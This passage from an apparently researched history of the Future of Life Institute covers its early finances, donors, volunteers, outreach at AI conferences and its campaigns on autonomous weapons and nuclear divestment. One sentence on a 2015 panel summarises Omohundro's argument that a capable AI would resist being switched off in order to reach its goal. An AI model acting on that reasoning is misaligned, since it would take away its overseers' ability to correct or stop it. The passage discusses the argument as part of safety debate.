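Someone other than FLI must also have paid some of the 2015 grants. FLI attributed 89 per cent of that year's $2.9 million, or about $2.58 million, to research grants. That is nearly $900,000 more than the total expenses on its tax return. Late payment cannot explain much of the difference. If FLI had counted grants in 2015 and paid them a year or two later, the expenses on its later tax returns would exceed those in its later annual reports by about $1.2 million. The actual excess for 2016 and 2017 combined was less than $100,000.

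However, the fund cannot have paid all the grants directly. If it had, FLI's expenses in 2015 would have been only about $320,000, the cost of everything except research grants. They were $1.7 million, so about $1.4 million in grants probably went through FLI's accounts. In 2016 and 2017 nearly all the grants must have, since the totals on FLI's returns are large enough to include them. FLI also thanks the foundation only in its 2015 report. Perhaps the foundation first paid some universities itself and later sent the money through FLI, but neither has explained the arrangement publicly.

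The gap is very close to the $1,186,000 that Open Philanthropy added to the competition, but this is probably a coincidence. Open Philanthropy could have paid its share of the research grants without FLI handling the money, because it had its own fund at the same foundation. Civic Intelligence, a database of charities' finances, lists a $57 million grant to it in 2016 from Good Ventures, which supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. But GiveWell describes the $1,186,000 as a grant to FLI, which would normally appear in FLI's revenue. The first payments to researchers were not due until September 2015, and many projects ran for two or three years, so it is unlikely that all of this money had gone out by December.

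Musk's contribution is harder to trace. Coren (2020) reviewed nearly two decades of the Musk Foundation's tax filings in *All the causes Elon Musk’s foundation has donated money to since 2002*. The foundation gave away an average of $493,801 a year up to 2015, less than $7 million in all, and had $57,000 left that year. It could not have supplied the $10 million at that time, so Musk must have paid another way. Coren calls donor-advised funds "essentially black boxes" because donors can use them to give anonymously and there is no deadline for paying out the money.

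In June 2016 the Silicon Valley Community Foundation published a searchable catalogue of nearly half a billion dollars in grants that its donor-advised funds had made in 2015, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Posts Donor-Advised-Fund Data to Quell Criticism* (2016). The catalogue could settle much of this, since it should include any direct payments from those funds to FLI's grantees in 2015.

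### What the institute ran on

FLI's annual reports show how much it spent on things other than grants. The amounts below are calculated by applying the reports' percentages to their rounded totals. The 2017 figures are from the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018).

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share spent on AI research | 89% | 84% | 61% |
| Everything else | About $319,000 | About $416,000 | About $780,000 |
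| Outreach, included in "everything else" | About $87,000 | About $182,000 | About $520,000 |

FLI's spending on its own activities more than doubled in two years, and most of the increase was for outreach. The outreach money went mainly to the website and, in 2017, to educational videos. That year FLI spent more on outreach alone than it had spent on all its activities besides research grants in 2016.

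FLI described its plans for 2016 in a funding request to Open Philanthropy. It expected to need about $150,000 for a two-person communications staff, $100,000 for a campaign on nuclear weapons, at least $150,000 for another AI conference and $20,000 for travel to other conferences. These add up to $420,000, almost exactly what FLI spent on everything except research that year. Outreach cost somewhat more than planned, and the nuclear projects cost less, at most 2 per cent of total spending, or about $52,000.

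### The donors

Tallinn and Matt Wage provided the seed money. Wage, a financial trader, was well known in effective altruism for taking a high-paying job so that he could give away much of his pay. There is no public record of how much of the $201,329 for 2014 came from each of them or from any other donors. American charities list their large contributors on a schedule to Form 990, but the public can see only parts of that schedule for a charity like FLI, according to the form's instructions (IRS, 2016). The names therefore come from FLI's own acknowledgments, which don't give amounts.

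Tallinn also paid for the whole Puerto Rico conference, which cost roughly $145,000. FLI thanked Wage, Nisan Stiennon, Jacob Trefethen and the writer and podcaster Sam Harris for funding "everything else" up to the end of 2015, apart from the grants programme. In its next report, FLI added Brian Corcoran and Alexander Tamas, the investor who had paid for Daniel Dewey's fellowship at FHI. In 2017 it added Lee Oxman, Aaron Merchak and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports other organisations in the field. Only Musk, Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and Wage appear in all three reports.

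In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000 in general support, which FLI could spend on any of its work. This was less than a tenth of what it had put into the research grants the year before, but it was more useful to the institute itself because it equalled about a quarter of FLI's spending outside research in 2016. Open Philanthropy based the decision largely on the Puerto Rico conference, which its staff had attended. They thought many prominent guests had left taking AI safety more seriously. Open Philanthropy had reservations about some of FLI's plans and intended to talk to FLI every three to six months before considering a renewal.

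Most of the money came from four donors. FLI counted 103 donations in 2015, but only four donors who gave at least $5,000. At most 99 donations came from other people, and each was under $5,000, so together they came to less than $495,000. The four large donors therefore supplied at least 76 per cent of the contributions on the tax return, and probably far more. If the smaller gifts averaged $500, for example, the four donors' share was about 98 per cent.

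By the same calculation, the eight largest donors gave at least 79 per cent of contributions in 2016, when there were 143 donations, and at least 67 per cent in 2017, when there were 160. Four of the eight largest donors in 2017 each gave $100,000 or more.

### What depending on so few people meant

Musk's gift could be spent only on research grants, at $2 million a year, so FLI could have millions of dollars and still need to ask for $100,000 to pay for its website and staff. A large donor can shape an institute this way without giving it any orders. The donors who covered the running costs had more influence over whether FLI survived than Musk, its largest donor, did.

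Two of the main donors also had formal roles. Tallinn was one of the five directors, and Musk sat on the scientific advisory board. The Future of Life Institute's later web page *Finances* states that donors other than Tallinn "do not influence FLI's positions". The page describes FLI's current practice, and no evidence has emerged that Musk chose grantees or dictated positions in the early years. Still, the people who run an institute are likely to keep its biggest donor in mind when they decide what to criticise. FLI now refuses money from companies trying to build AGI. Musk gave as an individual, but in 2017 FLI listed OpenAI among his companies.

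The institute might have survived the loss of one donor. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that FLI could have raised most or all of its 2016 budget without the $100,000. It expected replacement donors to have similar values and priorities, such as other effective altruists. That made FLI less dependent on any one donor but more dependent on a single community's opinion of its work. FLI also had net assets at the end of 2016 worth nearly three times that year's running costs, although some of the money may have been set aside for grantees.

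Such income can be uneven. According to later tax returns, FLI's revenue fell from $2.4 million in 2019 to $482,479 in 2020. The institute had no endowment in its early years, but in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum and a guest at Asilomar, made a donation so large that FLI now treats part of it as one and says that it helps to guarantee the institute's independence.

### Directors and volunteers

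The five founders ran FLI as its board of directors. Tegmark was president, Chita-Tegmark was treasurer, Krakovna was secretary, and Aguirre and Tallinn were the other members. None of them took pay from FLI in these years. Tegmark and Aguirre were full-time professors, and Krakovna and Chita-Tegmark were doctoral students when they started FLI. FLI told its donors that the board and volunteers did most of the leadership and administration, so it paid only for tasks they could not do themselves, such as filing legal documents.

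Richard Mallah volunteered for FLI in 2015 while working full-time for the software company Cambridge Semantics. He attended nearly a dozen AI conferences and workshops that year, helped to organise some of them, and spoke or sat on panels at even more. He also started a partnership with the engineers' association IEEE, collected thousands of signatures for the open letters and wrote what was then FLI's most popular article, on the year's breakthroughs in AI. He understood machine learning, which none of the founders except Krakovna had studied professionally, so he could talk to researchers at these events as a colleague.

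The 2015 report pictures fourteen people as "Core Team & Volunteers", including Jim Babcock, who had helped to start the Citadel house. Nine of them are missing from the equivalent page a year later. Many of the early helpers were students or had other careers, so some turnover was to be expected, but the institute had to find and train someone new each time a person left.

By 2016 much of the volunteers' work was translation and online publicity. David Stanley, a postdoctoral researcher in neuroscience at Boston University, coordinated a group that put in over 300 hours that year and translated nine popular pages into eight languages. That is about two months' work for one full-time employee. It averages about 25 hours a month, as little as MIRI received from its 450 registered volunteers in 2013. The 300 hours don't include work by the founders and Mallah, whose time was worth much more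 to FLI.

Some of the volunteers' projects reached places that the founders could not. Eric Gastfriend, who had been with FLI almost from the start, led a bilingual team that built contacts with AI laboratories in Japan. In 2017 the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence published the team's translation of the research priorities document. At Asilomar that January, guests had realised how few Russian researchers they knew. Jacob Beebe helped recruit Russian translators and ran FLI's Russian social media.

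### The first paid staff

In August 2015 GiveWell noted that FLI had run its grants competition without a public relations professional, even though the awards attracted a fair amount of press coverage. GiveWell was pleased with how the publicity had gone, but thought FLI had taken a real risk.

Three months later FLI started to recruit. Less Wrong's index of posts about the institute dates Krakovna's advertisement to 17 November 2015. She described FLI as mostly run by volunteers and offered two jobs. A project coordinator, preferably living near Boston, would organise events and deal with the media. An editor, who could live anywhere, would turn the "fledgling news site" into the leading source of information on how new technologies might transform the world. The editor would have a budget for commissioning articles and access to FLI's experts, but would have to enjoy working without close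 supervision because the managers all had other work.

Ariel Conn was writing for the website by 8 December 2015, the date of *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!* (Conn, 2015), a notice of vacancies at Oxford. That was three weeks after the advertisement, so Conn had either started very quickly or already been working for FLI. When Open Philanthropy assessed FLI's plans for 2016, it wrote that the institute had recently hired someone to write and select news and would have two communications staff. The budget of $150,000 suggests about $75,000 for each, including any expenses.

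A year later the paid team was still small, and it was not always clear who was staff and who was a volunteer. In a podcast that the Future of Life Institute (2016) released on 30 December, Stanley and Lucas Perry introduced themselves as project coordinators, but the annual report for the same year featured Stanley as its outstanding volunteer. Mallah, the outstanding volunteer of 2015, now had a director's title. The report for 2017 lists the two groups separately, with eleven volunteers and a core team of six: Conn, Mallah, Perry, Stanley, Tucker Davey and Jessica Cussins.

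FLI had paid workers by 2017, although its tax returns list no salaries until 2021. Its 2016 report mentions "a very small group of full-time employees". FLI most likely paid these people as contractors, whose fees belong on a different line of the return. An advertisement for a later project coordinator offered to pay that person as a contractor.

### The scientific advisory board

Krakovna had insisted in 2014 that the advisory board was not just for prestige, and some of its members plainly did work for the institute. Frank Wilczek suggested FLI's first project and helped to write it. Stuart Russell supplied much of the institute's knowledge of AI and many of its introductions to people in the field. George Church advised on biotechnology. In 2015 Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at MIT, led work on a separate open letter about the digital economy and the inequality that technology might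 worsen. Over a thousand people signed it, including five Nobel laureates. Stephen Hawking explained FLI's aims at a Google conference and answered the public's questions on Reddit. FLI also intended to offer board members to journalists who wanted an expert's comment, which Open Philanthropy thought might improve the coverage.

Others seem to have contributed mainly their names. Alan Alda had moderated FLI's launch, but Krakovna could justify Morgan Freeman's place only by what he might do. FLI's annual reports for 2015 to 2017 do not mention any work by either actor. Their fame may have helped to attract attention in 2014, when the institute had little else to offer, but it did nothing to reassure AI researchers who suspected that the subject was science fiction.

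Thirteen of the advisory board's fourteen members in 2017 were also men, according to Wikipedia. The one woman was presumably Francesca Rossi, who was among the very few members working in AI. The imbalance was smaller among the five directors who ran FLI, two of whom were women. The founders had filled the advisory board largely with eminent physicists and other famous people they could reach, most of whom were men. An institute that hoped to speak for a broad consensus about humanity's future would have been more convincing with a board drawn less from its founders' own contacts.

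### Cheap but stretched

Tegmark told donors in 2015 that their money went into "impact, not administration", and FLI reported spending nothing on fundraising in any of its first three annual reports. His claim is fair if only cash spending is counted. But the percentages make FLI look more efficient than it was, because the research grants were so large that every other cost looks small. The percentages also leave out the founders' time, which their universities and other employers in effect subsidised. If the five directors together did the work of two full-time people, and FLI had paid for it at the rate it budgeted for its communications staff, its running costs in 2015 would have been nearly 50% higher.

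FLI's unpaid founders were better suited to some kinds of work than others. Open Philanthropy praised FLI's "ability to execute" after Puerto Rico, where a small group with excellent contacts could concentrate on one event. It was less happy with the grants competition, which needed months of steady attention to schedules, budgets and applicants' questions. That was likely to be harder for professors with other duties.

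Lack of time may also have limited what FLI attempted. In the 2015 report, Tegmark saw an opportunity to develop a biotechnology programme similar to the one for AI, but the reports for the next two years describe no such programme. Money may have been the obstacle, since no donor had offered $10 million for biotechnology. But the programme would also have needed someone to run it, and even in 2017 FLI's core team had only six people to handle two large causes, a conference, a website and the supervision of 37 grants.

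## Contact with AI researchers and companies between the conferences

In the two years between FLI's big conferences, its people mostly met AI researchers at events that others organised, which suited an institute with few staff and little money for travel. They gave talks, sat on panels, ran a booth and helped academics set up workshops.

### At the field's own conferences

In the same month as the Puerto Rico conference, Tegmark, Mallah, Russell and Rossi went to the AAAI's annual meeting. Conn reported that Russell spoke there on the long-term future of AI to about 500 people, more than six times as many as had been in Puerto Rico. Tegmark spoke at a new workshop on AI, ethics and society, and presented FLI's grants programme at a session on funding. Initial proposals were due on 1 March, so researchers who heard him had about a month to apply.

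In July 2015 Mallah ran an FLI booth at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where, according to Conn, he talked to hundreds of researchers about safety. This was limited contact, and FLI did not record what came of the conversations.

The most ambitious event was "Algorithms Among Us", a symposium in December 2015 at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS), another major machine learning conference. FLI helped with it but did not start it. In *Machine Learning Futures 1* (2016), Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning who sat on the first panel, traces its background to the 2014 NIPS banquet, a few weeks before the Puerto Rico conference. He and some colleagues thought public fear of superintelligence was ridiculous, but agreed that if they stayed out of the debate, other people would speak for them. The 2015 NIPS organising committee then revived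 symposia, a longer format for subjects of wide interest, and chose this proposal as one of three.

Three academics, Adrian Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan, proposed the symposium. All three had attended the Puerto Rico conference, which Shanahan had helped to organise. FLI co-sponsored the symposium, according to Conn (2015) in *NIPS Symposium 2015*. CSER's *NIPS 2015* records that the organisers thanked Mallah for helping to set up the event, and Krakovna and Conn for work on the organisation and the web page. The programme moved from near-term issues to human-level AI and then to "Research priorities for beneficial AI", much like the one in Puerto Rico.

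Nearly 4,000 people attended NIPS that year, according to *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015), but there is no separate count for the symposium. The panelists included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Shane Legg of DeepMind, Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft and Andrew Ng of Baidu. Ng compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri. He argued that even the best forecasters cannot see five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Shanahan replied that someone who knows nothing about what happens after five years cannot rule out general AI in twenty. His reply is correct, but it does not show which research would be useful now.

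LeCun said he could think of no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine. This misses Omohundro's point that a capable system would have a reason to preserve itself anyway, because it cannot reach its goal if someone switches it off. Legg called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized". He wanted more work on specific problems, such as how to interrupt a system safely and how to contain it.

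Conn (2015) concluded in *The AI Wars* that the panellists disagreed mostly about when to start safety work, and hardly at all about whether to do it. Conn wrote for FLI, and this is a generous reading of Ng, who was glad that others studied safety but did not want to spend his own time on it. Still, Ng said so on stage at NIPS, to an audience from his own profession that a private meeting could not have reached.

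### The workshops of 2016

For 2016, FLI counted 17 conferences that its members attended, 15 invitations to speak and four events it helped to organise. In its annual report, FLI called this "an increase of 36 AI safety events" over 2015. The three figures add up to 36, so the increase would be right only if FLI had done none of these things in 2015. FLI probably also counted some events more than once.

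The Future of Life Institute reported that it had co-organised and sponsored two of that year's workshops, "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at ICML and one at NIPS on interpretability, or how people can understand what a complex system is doing. FLI also claimed an important role in a workshop on ethics and safety at the AAAI conference. The call for papers for the ICML workshop (Steinhardt 2016, *CfP*) lists six official organisers, none of them on FLI's staff. The NIPS programme (2016) lists three organisers for the interpretability workshop, again none from FLI. FLI's people may have helped behind the scenes, as Mallah had in 2015, or FLI may mainly have contributed money.

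FLI's connection to the ICML workshop came more through its grants than through its staff. Five of the six organisers (Jacob Steinhardt, Thomas Dietterich, Percy Liang, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI) wrote papers that FLI lists among the results of its grants. The sixth was Weller. The workshop covered how a system can stay reliable in conditions unlike those it was trained on, how it can adapt to them, and how people can monitor it.

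A second version followed at NIPS in December 2016, with 29 papers. It added the question of how a system can learn what people value, which is closer to the long-term concerns of MIRI and FHI. In the call for this version, Steinhardt thanks Open Philanthropy, CSER and another Cambridge centre for their support, but not FLI. According to CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, such workshops make safety part of the wider field and give researchers somewhere to publish. Having somewhere to publish matters a good deal because a young academic who cannot publish on a subject has little reason to stay with it.

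Almost 6,000 people attended NIPS 2016. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) was pleased by how much of the programme dealt with safety. She described the FLI-sponsored workshop as focused on near-term issues, while the one funded by other groups also covered long-term problems. So by the end of 2016, work on long-term safety could appear at a leading conference without FLI's sponsorship. The range was still narrow, since most of the papers she highlighted dealt with inferring people's goals from their behaviour.

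### Dietterich, from guest to organiser

Thomas Dietterich was president of the AAAI in January 2015, when he sat on the law and ethics panel in Puerto Rico. On 1 July FLI announced a $200,000 grant to him. Krakovna's slides *AI Risk Why and How* give the project's full title as "Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation". Anomaly detection means recognising that an input is unlike anything a system has dealt with before.

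He soon began to speak about the programme in public. That summer he discussed it on American public radio with Tegmark and another grantee, Manuela Veloso, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015). In December he gave the opening overview at the NIPS symposium and was the only person to sit on all three of its panels. In June 2016 he helped organise the ICML workshop, whose call for papers covered how a system can identify bad inputs and respond conservatively, a topic very close to that of his grant. The same year he and three colleagues published a paper on how much data a system needs to detect rare patterns, which FLI counted among its grantees' results.

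In under eighteen months, Dietterich went from guest to grantee to organiser of a safety workshop. FLI was only partly responsible. He was already a leader of the profession, and anomaly detection was an established subject in machine learning, so he did not have to change his research much. But FLI paid him to treat anomaly detection as a safety problem, and its events brought him together with others who did the same.

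### Dinners and a session at OpenAI

The smaller meetings were mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the companies and several of the donors were based. In 2015 Krakovna organised two dinners on machine learning safety to introduce FLI's grantees to other researchers and discuss promising directions. Russell answered questions at one. Conn's review of the year does not include the number of guests or any decisions they made.

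On 29 June 2015, two days before the grants were announced, FLI held a dinner in San Francisco with Russell, Shanahan, Tallinn and Ilya Sutskever as speakers. Sutskever was then at Google and soon afterwards helped to found OpenAI. Conn describes the dinner as media outreach, so its main purpose was probably publicity. At least ten of the thirteen people in FLI's photograph of the evening were from FLI, MIRI or FHI.

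Earlier that day, several of the same people had led a session on the future of AI at SciFoo, a gathering of scientists at Google. The Future of Life Institute's *Future of AI at SciFoo 2015* (2015) names the organisers as Tegmark, Tallinn, Shanahan, Bostrom and the psychologist Gary Marcus. A month later Krakovna and Aguirre spoke at an effective altruism conference at Google's headquarters, where Musk joined a panel with Russell, Bostrom and Nate Soares, the head of MIRI.

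The best-documented of these conversations took place in October 2016 at OpenAI's "unconference", a meeting at which the participants set much of the programme. More than 150 people came, according to OpenAI's *Report from the Self-Organizing Conference*. Krakovna moderated a session on AI safety with Soares and Jelena Luketina. *OpenAI Unconference on Machine Learning* (Krakovna, 2016) recounts that the session became a broad introduction for newcomers.

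One question was how a machine's goals could represent the values of all humanity. The moderators split this into two problems. Designers must first get the machine's values into the small range that people could live with at all, and then find a fair average within that range. The moderators thought people underestimate the first problem and overestimate the second, because they notice how human values differ and overlook how much those values have in common. The distinction is useful, but the second problem is also the political one that Hibbard raised a few months later against the Asilomar principles.

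Participants also considered giving a machine a list of forbidden actions. Such a list would not block shortcuts that nobody foresaw, while a list of permitted actions would rule out creative solutions, such as a famous unexpected move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Ian Goodfellow, who had organised the unconference, described how a change to an image too small for a person to see can make a system misclassify the image with great confidence. He was working on that problem in current systems, and participants discussed it alongside concerns about far more capable ones.

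### What companies contributed

The companies' contact with FLI was mostly through a few senior researchers:

| Company | Advice on the Puerto Rico programme | Other contact | Signed the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | All three founders | Legg on two NIPS panels | Hassabis and colleagues |
| Google | Peter Norvig | Sutskever at the San Francisco dinner | Norvig |
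| Microsoft | Eric Horvitz | Dwork on two NIPS panels | Horvitz |
| Facebook | None recorded | LeCun on two NIPS panels and at Asilomar | LeCun |
| OpenAI | Not yet founded | Safety session at its unconference; Altman at Asilomar | Not yet founded |

These people gave FLI time and advice and let it use their names. A head of research who signed expressed a personal view and did not commit the company to anything.

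None of the companies is known to have given FLI money. FLI stated that all of the $2.6 million it spent in 2016 came from philanthropic donations, and the donors it thanked by name were individuals and Open Philanthropy. The unnamed donations could include a small gift from a company. The lack of company money helped FLI look independent, although Musk had his own interests in AI.

DeepMind had the closest ties to FLI. Laurent Orseau, one of its researchers, attended the Puerto Rico conference and later wrote the paper on safely interruptible agents with Stuart Armstrong, whose work FLI was funding through Bostrom's grant. By January 2017 Krakovna, one of FLI's five directors, had joined DeepMind as a safety researcher, and her slides for *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* (2017) list her affiliation as "FLI / DeepMind". Her move gave FLI a direct link to a leading laboratory,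 but it also meant that a director worked for a company FLI might one day need to criticise.

Some cooperation between companies and academics took place without FLI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), published in June, set out five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its six authors came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and none worked for FLI. However, Dario Amodei had reviewed FLI's grant proposals, Paul Christiano held one of its grants, and Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt had attended the Puerto Rico conference.

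### The IEEE and the Partnership on AI

Mallah spoke to the standards association of the IEEE, the world's largest professional body for engineers, in December 2015. According to Newman's *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2017), the association had begun informal work on the ethics of AI late that year and launched a public initiative in April 2016. Given the timing, Mallah may have influenced the plans, but Newman does not mention FLI.

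IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a draft written by more than a hundred experts and released for public comment, has a chapter on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Mallah and Malo Bourgon of MIRI chaired the committee responsible for that chapter. The committee warned that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, and that adding safety to a finished system may be hard. Rossi co-chaired another committee, on building human values into machines, and Tallinn was a member.

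FLI and its allies had put their main concern into a document from a mainstream engineering body, but the draft was not binding. By then the IEEE had approved three standards projects connected with the initiative, on ethical design, transparency and data privacy, but none dealt specifically with advanced AI.

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a body to develop good practice and inform the public. Conn (2016) names six of its leaders in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*. Three of them had served on the organising committee for the Puerto Rico conference: Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Horvitz, and Rossi, who was now at IBM. Rossi also sat on FLI's advisory board.

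FLI was not among the early members of the Partnership on AI. The Partnership added 22 organisations in May 2017, including FHI, but FLI is not on the list published by Data & Society (2017), a research institute that joined at the same time. FLI is also not among the 18 new members announced in August 2018 (Partnership on AI, 2018). The Partnership's old website has an undated entry for FLI among its nonprofit partners, so it did join at some point. Before then, FLI was connected to the Partnership through individuals who represented their own employers.

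### Early contact with policymakers

FLI did much less with governments. In September 2015 it held an event with CSER at Policy Exchange, a London think tank. Russell, Bostrom, Shanahan, Osborne and Huw Price discussed AI safety with an audience that included "many British members of parliament", in Conn's words. FLI again relied on academics it had already brought together, and none of the five was an FLI founder.

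That June, Russell and Soares had joined a Washington panel on AI policy hosted by another think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. In October, Tegmark and Bostrom spoke by invitation at a United Nations event on AI safety.

Conn's review does not report what the politicians or diplomats thought of these talks, and FLI did not claim that any law or policy followed from them. Its two open letters of 2015 may have reached more officials, since FLI reported that the White House's studies of AI cited them. At the end of 2016, Tegmark expected the next year's work with the United Nations to concern nuclear and autonomous weapons, which governments were already preparing to meet about.

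## Campaigns on weapons, nuclear risk and public opinion

FLI's conferences worked partly because it asked little of attendees. From July 2015 it also supported campaigns for specific action by governments and investors, which some people strongly opposed. This risked the neutral reputation that had made sceptical researchers willing to accept its invitations.

### The letter against autonomous weapons

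An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch recruited Stuart Russell to a new campaign against such weapons in 2013, and in 2015 he addressed United Nations talks on them in Geneva. Russell (2022) recalls telling the diplomats that small armed drones could become weapons of mass destruction, because nobody has to supervise each one and an attacker could release a million at once. The talk made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and British. He and his allies in AI concluded that presentations would not be enough.

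The open letter on autonomous weapons was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). He and Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI, announced it on 28 July 2015 at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, wrote that FLI had "helped organize" it. FLI hosted the text, checked the signatures and managed the list, and Richard Mallah collected more names at a conference in Berlin. Two years later, FLI's *November 2017 Newsletter* (2017) described the letter as "released by" FLI, without mentioning whose idea it was.

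The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) argued that if any major military power pushed ahead with these weapons, an arms race was virtually inevitable. It said that because autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare materials, they would become cheap, reach the black market and end up with terrorists and dictators as "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The letter also appealed to AI researchers' own interest, warning that AI weapons could turn the public against the whole field.

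FLI was now backing a very different kind of text from its January letter:

| | January 2015 | July 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | More research on robust and beneficial AI | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control" |
| Who would have to act | Researchers and their funders | Governments |
| Forecast | None | Such weapons are feasible "within years, not decades" |
| Signatures now | 11,251 | 34,378 |

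The phrase "meaningful human control" had no agreed definition. Heather Roff, a political scientist, said in Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* that everyone liked the sound of it but still had to work out what it meant. Four weeks before the letter, FLI had awarded her project $104,000 to help define it. FLI was supporting a ban before the research it was funding could show what a ban should cover. This was not a fatal weakness in the proposal, because diplomats often settle such definitions during negotiations.

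### Who signed and who objected

More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed the letter by the day after the announcement, and Russell gives an eventual total of 4,667. The best-known signatories from industry were Hassabis, LeCun, Horvitz and Norvig. Popular Science counted more than 50 engineers and researchers from Google, many of them at DeepMind. The copy published by Stop Killer Robots (2015), the campaign for a ban, also lists a design lead from IBM's Watson division.

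LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had previously told the magazine that alarm about AI was largely irrelevant and bad for the field. They could still sign the letter because it dealt with machines that engineers would soon be able to build and made no claims about superintelligence. AI researchers apparently found it easier to support a ban on weapons than a warning about human extinction, even though the ban would require much more of governments.

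The objections came mostly from people who studied military robots or the ethics of war. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thought that autonomous weapons might harm fewer civilians than human soldiers do, and that a ban was premature (Georgia Tech, 2015). According to Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, the journalist Evan Ackerman made a similar case and added that nobody could stop the technology. In *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, Simpson, an Oxford philosopher and former Royal Marines commando, preferred regulation and arms control to a ban.

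Galliott (2015), the harshest critic, called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless" in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*. He had supported the campaign in its early days before changing his mind. He argued, among other things, that no robot can really kill without human intervention. Walsh published a detailed reply in The Conversation, *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, in which he disagreed profoundly but welcomed the debate.

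Arkin's objection is the most serious, since a ban that led to more civilian deaths would be hard to defend. Russell answers that Arkin assumes armies would use autonomous weapons much as they use remotely piloted drones. If the weapons were cheap enough for more groups to use them, more often and against different targets, total deaths could rise even if each attack were more accurate. This is a good reply to the claim that accuracy alone settles the matter, but it does not establish whether the harm from wider use would outweigh the benefit of greater accuracy.

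Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that he hoped the letter would "help move the UN talks along". The Future of Life Institute later said it contributed to the UN's decision to set up a group of governmental experts on the subject. Governments had been discussing these weapons since 2014, so the letter was at most one influence among several. As of 2022, the United States and Russia were still blocking talks on a binding treaty.

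### The pension fund in Cambridge

In autumn 2015 Tegmark invited scientists, students, disarmament campaigners and a few potential donors to his home to discuss nuclear weapons. One of the campaigners describes the evening in Truthout's *Cambridge City Council Divests From Nuclear Weapons Production*. Susi Snyder joined by Skype to present Don't Bank on the Bomb, a project of the Dutch peace organisation PAX. The project publishes an annual report on the financial institutions that invest in nuclear weapons makers. FLI became a partner and supported further research into these investments.

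The American government planned to spend about $1 trillion over 30 years on its nuclear arsenal. In *Cambridge Divests $1 Billion From Nukes Following Grassroots Campaign* (2016), Lucas Perry, who ran the campaign for FLI, blamed this partly on lobbying by the manufacturers. He argued that divestment would take money from the companies and stigmatise their product. He believed that stigma had helped to change policy on land mines and cluster munitions.

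On 19 January 2016 Perry and Tegmark met Denise Simmons, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and drafted a resolution with her. FLI's team wrote a 207-page report on the city's investments and possible replacements. They found that only 1.8 per cent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index were directly involved in producing nuclear weapons, so a pension fund could easily avoid them. According to Truthout, the campaigners worked "quite quietly" to avoid alerting local people who sided with the arms industry. This is a normal campaign tactic, but it differed from FLI's approach at conferences, where it had built its reputation by inviting sceptics.

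The council voted unanimously for the resolution on 21 March. Simmons announced the result on 2 April at a conference at MIT that FLI had helped to organise. More than 200 people attended, and the speakers included William Perry, a former US defence secretary. In June the national association of mayors commended the city, according to FLI's *U.S. Conference of Mayors Supports Cambridge Nuclear Divestment*.

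In its annual report for 2016, FLI said that the council had voted to divest its $1 billion pension fund. The resolution, which Don't Bank on the Bomb (2016) reproduces in full, only put the council on record against the investments and asked the city manager to work with the retirement board "to ensure divestment" and report back. Perry more accurately called the vote a recommendation. A council cannot order such a board to sell. In neighbouring Somerville, the retirement board explained that it could vote on fossil fuel divestment only after its own analysis and in line with its legal duties (City of Somerville's *Somerville Retirement Board Statement on Fossil Fuel Divestment*).

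The $1 billion was also the size of the whole fund. If nuclear weapons companies made up 1.8 per cent of it, for example, the board would have had to sell about $18 million of shares. The total could be higher because the resolution also covered institutions that invest in those companies.

FLI's annual report for 2017 does not mention a sale. The council had also asked for a public forum on divestment, and the City of Cambridge (2018) listed one for January 2018, with Lucas Perry speaking on individual investors' portfolios. In November 2025 campaigners were still asking the state legislature to make public pension funds divest from weapons of mass destruction. In *Massachusetts Should Divest from Armageddon*, Harrison (2025) gave legislators five examples of the state divesting for moral or policy reasons, none of which concerned nuclear weapons.

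### Scientists and the nuclear ban treaty

The UN General Assembly voted in October 2016 to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons. In early 2017, FLI began working with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the coalition that had led the effort. FLI contributed another open letter, signed by 3,754 scientists, including 31 Nobel laureates.

Conn, Lucas Perry and both Tegmarks went to the talks in March 2017. They presented the letter to the conference president, held an event on the financial stigma of nuclear weapons and helped host a reception for scientists and diplomats, according to the Future of Life Institute's *March 2017 Newsletter* (2017). In June FLI showed delegates a five-minute video of statements from some signatories.

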